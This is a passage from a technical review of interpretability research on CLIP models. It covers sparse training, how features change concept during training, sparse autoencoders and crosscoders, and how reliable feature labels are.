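Finally, Qin and colleagues limited the logit scale, the number that multiplies similarities in the loss. Lower limits gave fewer active features, but accuracy fell substantially at a limit of 20. They don't have a full explanation. One likely reason is that a lower scale requires a larger difference in similarity. To give the right caption a probability of 99% against 32,767 equally similar wrong ones, the model needs the following lead:

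| Logit scale | Required lead in cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.75 |

With non-negative vectors, a large lead requires wrong pairs to share very few active features. At a scale of 20, most photos probably can't achieve the required lead, because a batch usually contains several similar captions.

### Does sparsity reduce accuracy?

For the main experiment, Qin and colleagues trained a larger model, ViT-L/14, on 2.2 billion pairs for about six epochs. The Sparse version had a logit-scale limit of 50 and the Sparse+ version a limit of 40. These are the results in percent, where retrieval means that the correct item ranks first:

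| Test | Dense baseline | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features active | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average of six classification sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Average of six fine-grained sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Classifying objects cropped from COCO | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the COCO image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
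| Finding the COCO caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The Sparse model's average classification accuracy is half a point higher than the dense baseline's, but the gain comes entirely from ImageNet-A, a set of photos that earlier classifiers got wrong. Without ImageNet-A, the dense baseline averages 76.6 and the Sparse model 76.4. With one training run per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

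Retrieval performance drops more, and the drop grows with sparsity. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparsity and the lower logit scale make the model focus on the main subject of an image. This would help with cropped objects but hurt with COCO captions, which often mention several things. If they are right, some of the apparent separation of concepts could come from leaving out secondary objects. A dense model with the same limit on the logit scale would help show whether the limit or the sparsity is responsible.

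The wide projection also adds about 42 million weights, or 14% of the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether these explain the gains. The small-scale test doesn't settle this, even though widening the dense model didn't help there. Without a ReLU, the dot product of two wide projections depends on the original 768-coordinate outputs $h$ and $g$ only through a 768 × 768 matrix:

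$$(W_{\text{image}}h)\cdot(W_{\text{text}}g)=h^{\top}\big(W_{\text{image}}^{\top}W_{\text{text}}\big)g.$$

The extra width therefore adds almost no flexibility to a dense model. A fairer control would give the dense model a nonlinear layer of similar size.

### Are its features more monosemantic?

Qin and colleagues compared their features with two public autoencoders for CLIP, one from the Prisma toolkit and one by Daujotas. They used Clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, with an OpenAI CLIP model as the judge. MetaCLIP here is a sample of 800,000 images from the collection used for training:

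| Features | Clarity on ImageNet | Clarity on MetaCLIP | Active features per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
| Prisma autoencoder | 0.519 | 0.509 | 916 |
| Daujotas's autoencoder | 0.521 | 0.450 | over 10,000 |
| Sparse | 0.549 | 0.542 | 469 |
| Sparse+ | 0.559 | 0.557 | 344 |

Sparse+ scored highest, but the images that activate each of its features are far from alike. If we rescale the ImageNet scores so that the baseline is 0 and identical images score 1, Sparse+ gets 0.14 and the Prisma autoencoder 0.07. The test counts every image that activates a feature above 0.001, so weak activations lower the score. Sparse+ features that are in use each activate on an average of about 9,000 ImageNet training photos, roughly the number in seven of the 1,000 classes. Some of these features may represent one broad concept rather than a mix of unrelated ones.

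The comparison also changes several things besides sparse training. The Prisma autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet images, and it takes its input from the second-to-last or last layers of ViT-B/32, a smaller model trained on different data. It also has almost three times as many active features per image as Sparse+, and having more active features tends to lower such scores by itself. A better test would train an autoencoder on the dense ViT-L/14 baseline, with the same width and number of active features as Sparse+. The current results can't establish whether sparse training separates concepts better than an autoencoder does.

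The difference in modality is more convincing. Using the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues, Qin and colleagues found that most Sparse+ features respond to both images and text, whereas most autoencoder latents favor one. The design gives a good reason to expect this. Two different autoencoder latents can link a photo to its caption if their decoder directions are similar. In Sparse CLIP, each feature is a separate coordinate, so it adds to the similarity only if it is active in both the photo and the caption. Features active in only one modality use up part of the vector's fixed length, which limits how similar the two vectors can be. If such features made up half of an image vector's squared length, its similarity to any caption could be at most 0.71.

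The loss also discourages a feature from representing dogs in photos and teapots in captions, because such a feature would make dog photos more similar to captions about teapots. The loss has less direct control over whether a feature mixes concepts within one modality. *Two Effects, One Trigger* points out that the CLIP loss pushes images away from non-matching texts but never directly away from other images. A feature can therefore respond to two kinds of photo as long as this does little to raise their similarity to the wrong captions.

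Some mixing remains. One Sparse+ feature responds to the word "conjunctivitis" and to some photos of eye makeup. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model may be poor at distinguishing makeup from inflamed eyes.

Sparse training may also produce absorption in the model itself. If captions of poodle photos always say "poodle", the model can match the photos to their captions without activating a general dog feature. The general feature remains useful if many of those captions say only "dog". Sparse CLIP's published tests don't measure absorption, so how often it occurs in that model is unknown.

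### Other models trained to be sparse

No one seems to have independently replicated Sparse CLIP yet. Repeating the main experiment would require processing about 13 billion image-text pairs for each model. The closest related results come from smaller models and from models trained on images alone.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, added a small non-negative network to a pretrained CLIP and trained it with a contrastive loss on 2.9 million pairs. The network kept CLIP's 1,024 coordinates. The images and texts that most activated each feature were more alike than in the original CLIP. An autoencoder had the same effect. But Yan and colleagues conclude that the features became more specific to one modality, the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found.

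The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its modality score is more than one standard deviation above the model's average, and text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below. A model could therefore have features of both types even if all its scores were close to 0.5. Their network was also much narrower than Sparse CLIP and started from embeddings that already had a modality gap.

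The effect of non-negativity on accuracy varies between studies. On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of SimCLR, an image-only contrastive method, from 68.7% to 69.4%. *Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 83.4% to 82.6% in its own runs.

Kuang and colleagues also propose a way to set the sparsity directly. They train an image model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photo, and add a loss term that pushes the distribution of its ReLU outputs toward one with a chosen share of zeros. On CIFAR-100, accuracy declined slowly until about 95% of the values were zero, then fell sharply. On ImageNet-100, a classifier using the sparse features reached 80.4% accuracy with 69% of them active and 71.9% with 1% active.

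Sparse CLIP keeps its accuracy with less than 1% of its features active, but its embedding has 55,296 coordinates, so hundreds are still active for each image. The number of active features is therefore more informative than the percentage when comparing models of different widths. Kuang and colleagues also found that Sparse CLIP's features were less statistically dependent on one another than those of some earlier methods. Independent features could still be polysemantic, because each could respond to several unrelated concepts.

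## How do features change their concept during training?

Reassignment is a change during training in the concept a feature responds to. For example, a feature that responds to David Beckham in a finished model may have responded to something else earlier.

Sparse CLIP makes reassignment fairly easy to study. Its features are numbered coordinates, and the ReLU stops training from rotating them freely, so researchers can look up the same feature at different points in training. Qin and colleagues looked up features in several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

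### Five checkpoints of one model

Qin and colleagues examined the Sparse+ model after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of its training. To name the features of the finished model, they ranked 98,619 words and 80,000 random web images by how strongly each activated a feature. They also looked at the top words and images at the earlier checkpoints.

At 1% of training, the model had processed about 130 million image-text pairs. Most features already responded to both images and text, and the distribution of modality scores was close to the final one. In the examples shown, the top words and images matched each other. So features don't usually seem to start with one modality and acquire the other after the first checkpoint, though this could have happened earlier. The researchers don't give the distribution for the untrained model, so it's hard to say how much of the overlap training had produced by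 then.

Activation density, which combines how often and how strongly a feature activates, changed much more. At 1% it was roughly ten times as high as at the end. This suggests that many features came to respond to fewer inputs, though weaker activations could explain part of the drop.

### Narrowing, broadening, merging and displacement

Qin and colleagues show detailed histories for six features. Here are five of them, sorted into four kinds of change:

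| Final concept | Early in training | Middle of training | End of training | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi | sports pictures, but no text | soccer | Messi, in images and text | narrowing |
| British | British-style houses | – | a wide range of British places and culture | broadening |
| dog rose | red fruit and assorted creatures | rose hips | dog roses, and still rose hips | narrowing, then merging |
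| conjunctivitis | eye makeup | – | the word "conjunctivitis", and still some photos of eye makeup | merging |
| David Beckham | beards and goatees | Ryan Gosling | Beckham | narrowing, then displacement |

The sixth feature began responding to Ryan Gosling at about the time the Beckham feature stopped, so the model kept the concept of Gosling in a different feature after the original one was reassigned.

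One can define these changes by comparing the set $A$ of inputs that activate a feature at an earlier checkpoint with the set $B$ at a later one. Two shares matter:

$$\text{share of old inputs kept}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad \text{share of new inputs that are old}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}.$$

Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 sports photos, and later only on the 20 of them that show Messi. The feature has narrowed, because it keeps only 2% of its old inputs and 100% of its current inputs come from the old set. If a feature for 200 photos of British houses grows to cover 2,000 photos of British things, including all the houses, it keeps 100% of its old inputs, and they make up 10% of its current ones. If a feature is completely displaced, its old and current inputs don't overlap, so both percentages are zero.

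Merging gives the same two shares as broadening. They differ in whether the added inputs belong to the same concept as the old ones, which is partly a matter of judgment. Rose hips are the fruit of roses, so the dog rose feature arguably represents a single plant. The feature for conjunctivitis and eye makeup is a clearer case of merging, and its text and image sides changed by different amounts.

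Qin and colleagues don't report these shares, and the top images alone can exaggerate a change. If a feature responds to both Gosling and Beckham but slightly more strongly to one, its top images could show almost only that man, as in the earlier example of cellphones and rulers. A small shift in strength could then replace him with the other man in the top images, although the feature still responds to both. The Gosling feature changed at the same time, which makes a real displacement more likely, but measuring activations on a fixed set of photos of both men would show whether it happened.

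### Knowledge or noise?

Qin and colleagues leave open whether knowledge or noise drives such changes. The model may have learned to tell two bearded men apart and reorganised its features to match, or random variation between batches may have shifted a feature from one concept to another.

The loss does not depend on which feature represents which concept. Swapping the indices of the Gosling and Beckham features in both encoders would leave every similarity unchanged. But training changes the weights in small steps, so a feature that moves from Gosling to Beckham probably responds to both for some time, which can make photos of Gosling more similar to captions about Beckham.

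The penalty for this overlap depends on how much the feature contributes to each vector. Suppose each vector has 300 equally active features, roughly as many as Sparse+ uses for an image. Sharing one more feature raises the similarity by 1/300. At a logit scale of 40, this increases the wrong caption's weight relative to the right one by only about 14%. If the feature instead accounts for 10% of each vector's squared length, the relative weight rises 55-fold. Weak features could therefore drift between concepts fairly easily, whereas a strong feature would have to change quickly or lose its old concept first.

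Five checkpoints are too few to establish the order of events in the Gosling case. The last interval alone covers 70% of training, or about nine billion image-text pairs. The second feature may have learned Gosling first, making the original one redundant, or the original may have moved to Beckham first, creating a need for another Gosling feature.

A better test would be to restart training several times from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. If feature 40397 turned into a Beckham feature in every run, the model's state at the checkpoint and the training data as a whole would largely determine the outcome. If it came to represent a different person in each run, chance would matter more.

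The six histories also can't show how common reassignment is. The researchers picked them as striking examples from 55,296 features in a single training run and don't give a rate. They caution that findings from their sparse models don't carry over directly to existing dense CLIP models. In those models, a concept need not belong to any one coordinate, so reassignment could look quite different.

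### Adapting CLIP without changing its weights

After pretraining, people often train CLIP further to adapt it to a particular task. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* whether this changes which concepts the model recognises or only how it connects them to classes.

They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 latents on ImageNet photos, using the output of the second-to-last attention layer of a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The autoencoder encodes each token separately, so it can show where in a photo a latent is active. They then applied the same autoencoder to CLIP and to versions of CLIP adapted with MaPLe. MaPLe leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few extra tokens for both encoders, using a small number of labelled images per class.

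For each class, they counted how many image patches activated each latent before and after adaptation, and identified the latents that were highly active. The table gives the average number of such latents per class for five of their 11 datasets, with accuracy on the classes used for adaptation:

| Dataset | High before and after | High only before | High only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
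|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Adaptation raised accuracy on Flowers102 by almost 32 points, while the most active latents stayed nearly the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. When they removed all but the top latents for each class, the adapted model classified images more accurately than the original did with the same number of latents.

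Results on classes left out of the adaptation also suggest that the connections changed. On Stanford Cars, a set of photos labelled by car model, accuracy on those classes fell from 66.5% to 60.6%, though the top latents again hardly changed.

The satellite images are the main exception. On EuroSAT, about 37% of the latents in the table that were highly active after adaptation had low activity before. The texture dataset is a milder exception, at about 16%. CLIP's training data probably contains relatively few satellite images, so the existing combinations of concepts may have suited them poorly. But a latent that becomes more active hasn't necessarily changed its concept.

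The design makes it easier to find features that stay the same than features that change. The extra tokens can alter the activations, but the frozen weights limit how far. The autoencoder also learned its dictionary from unadapted CLIP, so it has no latents for directions that appear only after adaptation, and these would mostly end up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues checked that the autoencoder worked on the adapted models, but they left full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change, to future work.

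### Full fine-tuning

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) later fine-tuned the whole image encoder together with a linear classifier on ImageNet. They analyzed the resulting embeddings with a TopK autoencoder trained on the original CLIP.

They also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images relative to one another. It is 1 if the arrangements are identical, and rotating an embedding doesn't change it. Feature overlap is the share of the original model's latents that are still active:

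| Model | CKA with original CLIP | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| average of original and fine-tuned weights (WiSE-FT) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the embedding | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| fine-tuning with a penalty on new latents (SAE-FT) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

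After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary's unexplained variance was above 1, so it described the embeddings worse than using the same average vector for every image would. Morelli and colleagues interpret the overlap of 0.19 as the loss of about 80% of the model's concepts.

That interpretation is probably too strong. Suppose fine-tuning moves the direction for dogs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the classifier changes with it. The old dog latent no longer activates on dogs, but the model still represents them. The low CKA shows that the embeddings did more than rotate, but not how many concepts disappeared.

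Other results in the same paper suggest that many concepts survived. When researchers classified CIFAR-100 photos by comparing them with CLIP's original text vectors, an ordinarily fine-tuned image encoder reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the original CLIP. Accuracy would probably have fallen much further if most concepts had vanished or their directions had moved far from the matching text vectors. However, the fine-tuned model comes from an earlier study and may differ from the one with the overlap of 0.19. Fine-tuning may add strong new components to the embedding, which could explain both the overlap and the accuracy. TopK keeps only the largest activations, so those components could push out latents whose concepts are still present.

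Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, penalises the model for activating latents that were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning. It also requires the dictionary to account for changes in the embedding. The high overlap therefore results partly from the training objective itself. More interestingly, the restriction didn't hurt accuracy. SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

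In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a photo of a pirate ship as a schooner. Its schooner latent was the most active, followed by its pirate ship latent. After SAE-FT, the order reversed and the model classified the photo correctly. This correction required a change in how strongly the latents activated, but no change in their concepts.

### Why separate dictionaries are misleading

A dictionary trained on one checkpoint can fail at another even if the concepts remain. Researchers can instead train a new dictionary for each checkpoint and match the latents, but some latents may not match even when the concepts are the same, because autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds learn different latents, as the SigLIP2 comparison showed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of latents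 were shared between seeds in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B.

If dictionaries like these were trained at two checkpoints, only 30% of their latents would match even if the model hadn't changed, so the unmatched 70% wouldn't show that features had changed. Training a second dictionary at the same checkpoint with a new seed would give a baseline. If 30% of latents match within a checkpoint and 24% match between checkpoints, changes in the model may account for the loss of about a fifth of the expected matches.

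Seed noise affects some latents more than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate, for each latent, of how likely a similar one is to reappear in another dictionary. Latents with a high chance of reappearing would be the best to follow through training. The paper also reports that unstable latents can reflect a stable group of directions that each dictionary divides up differently. Then it makes more sense to compare the space that several latents span than to match them one by one.

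The results also depend on whether latents are matched across checkpoints by their activations or by their decoder directions. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two small language models and matched latents whose activations were correlated. After less than 1% of training, the latents that persisted through most of it already had activation patterns close to their final form, but their decoder directions were still far from final. Matching by direction would have counted many of these latents as new, even though they responded to much the same inputs.

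The closest study of a vision model combines two of these approaches. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on ImageNet for 300 epochs. To look for a latent at another epoch or layer, they applied its original dictionary there and searched for the best match in a dictionary trained at that point. They kept the higher of the two activation correlations, so a latent could count as present even if its direction had changed or one dictionary had missed it.

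Features often became detectable in earlier layers as training went on, mostly in the early epochs, which doesn't necessarily mean their concepts changed. But the share of latents dominated by one ImageNet class rose from 8% at epoch 1 to 33% at epoch 300. This fits the narrowing in Sparse CLIP, although each epoch had its own dictionary, so the increase could come from new latents rather than old ones narrowing. The classifier was also trained on class labels, which encourage such features more directly than contrastive training does.

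### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints at once. If $h^{(t)}$ is the activation that an input produces at checkpoint $t$, the crosscoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one set of latent activations $z$, then reconstructs each checkpoint separately:

$$z=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}h^{(t)}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{h}^{(t)}=W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}z+b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

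Every latent has one activation per input but a separate decoder direction $d_i^{(t)}$ for each checkpoint. The lengths of these directions can vary, and they show when the model uses a latent. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which applies the method to language models, compares the lengths at different checkpoints. For two checkpoints, the relative length is

$$\frac{\|d_i^{(2)}\|}{\|d_i^{(1)}\|+\|d_i^{(2)}\|}.$$

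A value near 0 means the latent belongs to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the later one, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

A crosscoder latent keeps its concept by design, since its activation on an input is the same for all checkpoints. Reassignment would therefore appear as a change in the directions that concepts use. Suppose a model has two features, and the Gosling case looked like this:

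| | Gosling latent | Beckham latent |
|---|---|---|
| decoder direction at 10% of training | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| decoder direction at 100% of training | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Gosling is present at both checkpoints but has moved from the first coordinate to the second. Beckham is new and uses the first coordinate.

In the final embedding of a dense CLIP, Gosling could move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without any reassignment, because training can rotate all the directions together by 90 degrees without changing the loss. Researchers would first have to find the rotation that best aligns the latents present at both checkpoints and undo it. Only the remaining movement could count as reassignment.

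Narrowing is harder to recognise. If a feature for sports pictures becomes a Messi feature, the crosscoder may represent this as a sports latent that fades and a Messi latent that grows. One could conclude that the first turned into the second only if their decoder directions were similar. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models, adds a step that determines separately at each checkpoint which latents are active. This might allow a single latent to respond to fewer inputs as training goes on.

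Crosscoders can also make checkpoints look more similar than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two language models with different architectures and finds many supposedly shared latents whose decoder directions are almost at right angles. The paper concludes that the standard training loss overestimates sharing when activations differ substantially. The angles alone don't prove this, because separately trained models can represent the same concept along different directions. But overestimated sharing is probably a greater risk when comparing checkpoints at 1% and 100% of training than when comparing two that are close together.

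A compromise is to train a series of dictionaries, one per checkpoint, each starting from the weights of the previous one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does this for language models. Each latent then keeps the same index across checkpoints, but some latents may change only because the dictionary has had more training. Continuing to train a dictionary on an unchanged checkpoint would show how often that happens.

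No one seems to have published a study that uses a shared dictionary to follow a dense contrastive model through pretraining. One obstacle is that developers of open models usually don't release intermediate checkpoints, as Qin and colleagues note. Another is that the dictionary may use separate latents for the same concept in images and in text. If it did this for Messi, a feature that first responded to photos of him and later also to his name would look like two features, one old and one new.

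## How far can a feature's label be trusted?

The "Lionel Messi" feature got its name from the words and images that activated it most. A label like this is a prediction about how the feature will respond to other images. It can be wrong because the feature also responds to something else, or because the feature stays inactive when the concept is present. Most checks look at images that activate the feature, so they are better at finding unwanted responses than failures to respond.

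### Ways to name a feature

The most common way to label a feature is to look at the images that activate it most strongly and name what they share, but several names often fit. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that texture and color often occur in the same place, so two latents can activate on nearly the same regions of the same images and still represent different properties.

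Qin and colleagues named each Sparse CLIP feature after its top words. They drew their 98,619 words from the first word of each synonym group in WordNet, a database of English words, and from the 20,000 most common English words. For most features, the top words agreed with the top images among the 80,000 they ranked, though they don't give a rate. The words can be indirect, as with the "British" feature, whose top words are mostly names of cities. The method works only if a feature represents the same thing in text and images, which isn't quite true of the conjunctivitis feature.

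A third method ignores activations and compares directions. If an autoencoder reads CLIP's final embedding, its decoder directions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore label latent $i$ with the word whose text vector $t_v$ is closest to the decoder direction $d_i$:

$$\text{label}(i)=\arg\max_{v}\;\cos(d_i,t_v).$$

The modality split weakens this method. Lee and colleagues estimated a cosine of only 0.58 between the image and text directions for baseball. If the text vector for the word "baseball" has a cosine of 0.7 with the text direction, and the rest of the vector is at right angles to both directions, its cosine with the image direction is only 0.41. A latent for the image direction could still get the right label if no other word is closer, but a strict threshold might reject that label.

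### How many latents have a reliable name?

Some word is always the closest, even when nothing in the vocabulary fits. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore accept a label only if it meets three conditions:

- The cosine is above 0.42.
- The best match is more than twice as strong as the second best.
- The word is the latent's single best match.

They also checked the top words by hand. These are the numbers of latents that met all three conditions in some of their dictionaries for CLIP ViT-L/14:

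| Autoencoder | Latents | Validated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU ($\lambda=0.003$) | 6,144 | 29 | 0.5% |
| TopK ($k=64$) | 6,144 | 238 | 3.9% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 6,144 | 140 | 2.3% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 12,288 | 132 | 1.1% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 24,576 | 121 | 0.5% |

The "over 120" concepts the paper reports are therefore a very small part of each dictionary, and wider dictionaries didn't yield more.

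The remaining latents aren't necessarily mixed. One rejected latent matched "hl" at 0.45 and "hri" at 0.44. Its top captions mention hard rock, a hawk, a harbour and a hen, so it seems to respond to words that start with h. The vocabulary has no good word for that. Zaigrajew and colleagues caution that their vocabulary contains many meaningless words and near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so the counts don't show how many concepts a dictionary has learned.

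The cosine threshold is also specific to their setup. When they subtracted the autoencoder's bias from the text vectors, the highest cosines were about 0.15 to 0.2. Without the subtraction, good matches exceeded 0.42. Over 95% of the words had the same best-matching latent either way.

Labels that pass can still be imprecise. The top captions for the latent labelled "alcoholic" are mostly about beer. The top four for "runnin" all mention a beach or the sea, so that latent may represent something narrower than running.

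### Using the labels to look for bias

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the CLIP embeddings of CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. It had an F1 score of about 0.99. They compared its predictions with the activations of six labelled latents. The "bearded" latent was more active on photos classified as male, "blondes" was more active on photos classified as female, and "glasses" was modestly associated with being classified as male.

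To test whether the classifier relied on these concepts, they raised the activation of each of the three latents in one photo of a woman and one of a man, then converted the result back into a CLIP embedding. The classifier's predictions moved in the expected directions and then levelled off. They also confirmed that the CelebA photos that most strongly activated each latent matched its label.

The association with beards may not be a bias, because a beard is good evidence that someone is male. The association with glasses is more interesting, but it depends more on the label's accuracy. If the "glasses" latent also responded to older faces, age could explain part of the shift. The analysis would also miss any bias involving any of the roughly 6,000 latents without a validated name.

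### A dog latent that misses poodles

Suppose a test set contains 100 photos of dogs, 30 of them poodles. A latent labelled "dog" activates on the 70 other dogs and on nothing else, perhaps because a poodle latent activates on the poodles instead. The "dog" latent's precision (the share of its activations that are correct) is 100%, but its recall (the share of dog photos it activates on) is only 70%.

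A coherence score doesn't reveal this fault and can even be higher because of it. Suppose a judge gives a similarity of 0.9 to two poodles, 0.8 to two other dogs, and 0.6 to a poodle and a dog of another breed. A latent that activates on all 100 dogs then has a Clarity of 0.72, while one that misses the poodles has a Clarity of 0.80.

Looking at a few images that don't activate the latent may not help either. If the 100 dog photos are among 10,000 photos, the latent is inactive on 9,930, and only 30 of those show a dog. A random sample of 50 from those 9,930 would contain no dogs 86% of the time. As with the Trump neuron, starting with photos known to show the concept is much more efficient. Here, that means dog photos sorted by breed.

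The missed dogs also have something in common, so the latent could miss the same poodle in a hundred photos. If it missed 30% of dogs at random, several photos of the same dog would probably activate it at least once.

### Does the latent respond to the dog or its fur?

Two latents labelled "dog" can differ in information scope, the term that Ro and colleagues use for how much of an image a latent depends on. They measure it with the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), which tests whether a latent stays active in the same place when its surroundings change slightly:

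1. For each latent, they take the five ImageNet validation photos that activate it most.
2. They make two crops of each photo, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but at different positions and with slightly different surroundings.
3. They record the latent's activation on each shared patch and rescale each of the two maps to sum to 1.
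4. They compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the maps, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much activation moves and how far.

If $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ are the two maps for photo $m$, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared area, the score is

$$\text{CDS}=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big).$$

In CLIP ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, so $D$ is 18.4. A latent whose activation stays on the same patch of fur scores 0. If all the activation moves four patches across and three down, the distance is 5 and the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27.

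Most latents had low scores, but each of the three CLIP encoders also had separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the two groups for each encoder (0.14 for ViT-B/16) and called the latents below it local and those above it global. They then removed each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained linear classifiers on what was left. Segmentation here means labelling every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The last two columns show results for the original vectors, then without global latents, then without local latents:

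| Encoder | Global latents | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29% | 74.8, 75.5, 64.9 | 25.9, 26.0, 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15% | 80.8, 81.3, 78.3 | 26.7, 26.4, 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14 at higher resolution | 32% | 80.7, 82.1, 82.9 | 24.9, 24.0, 15.5 |

Removing the local latents hurt segmentation badly in all three encoders, which is expected if they carry local detail. In SigLIP2, segmentation fell from 35.6 to 16.9 without the local latents, but only to 35.4 without the global ones. However, there are two to six times as many local latents as global ones, so removing them probably discards more information of every kind. Removing random groups of the same sizes would help control for this.

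A low CDS doesn't prove that a latent uses only local information. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced which parts of an image cause a CLIP latent to activate, and found that these often differ from the patches where it is active. One latent seemed to detect an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. Shifting the crop by one patch would usually leave the whole face in view, so the latent could stay active on the mouth and get a low CDS even though it depends on the rest of the face.

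### Trying to prove a label wrong

A good label should predict activations on images that nobody used to write it. Gu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 latents for each dataset and encoder. For each latent, they chose five pairs of new images with similar embeddings but very different activations. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then had to pick the image that activated the latent more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are its accuracies for SigLIP2, in percent:

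| Evidence about the latent | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text description | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| top images | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 71.8 |
| top images and images with low activation | 67.9 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 73.5 |
| the same, plus edited reconstructions | 69.2 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 73.9 |

The text descriptions, which the same language model wrote from the top images, were less useful than the images themselves. Images with low activation helped considerably, because they show what the latent doesn't respond to. Gu and colleagues made the reconstructions by raising or lowering the latent's activation and using a decoder to turn the changed patch vectors back into pictures. The reconstructions usually helped a little more, though on ImageNet they lowered accuracy for another encoder, DINOv3.

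The accuracies would probably be higher on random pairs of images, since the test pairs were chosen to be difficult. Difficult pairs make the test good at finding missed cases. For the faulty dog latent, a pair might contain a terrier and a poodle, and the label "dog" would give no reason to choose one over the other.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a similar test. A captioning model describes each part of an image, and a language model proposes a label for a latent from five of the images that activate it most. A language model then predicts the latent's activation on each part of five other top images and five random ones, using only the label and the captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They applied the test to SigLIP and two other image encoders, and checked it with a user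 study.

The standard measures of interpretability, including the MonoSemanticity score, did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a latent with coherent images doesn't necessarily have a label that predicts its activations. But this test would rarely reveal the dog latent's fault, because if 3% of photos show poodles, a set of five random photos includes a poodle only 14% of the time.

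A more direct approach is to construct counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) has a language model propose an explanation of what a feature detects and then write texts intended to disprove that explanation. To look for missed cases, the model rewrites texts that activate the feature, keeping their meaning but changing the wording and style. If the feature stops activating, it probably depended on the wording. A similar test of a dog latent in CLIP could look for false alarms using photos of wolves, fur coats and empty leashes.

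### Choosing the labels in advance

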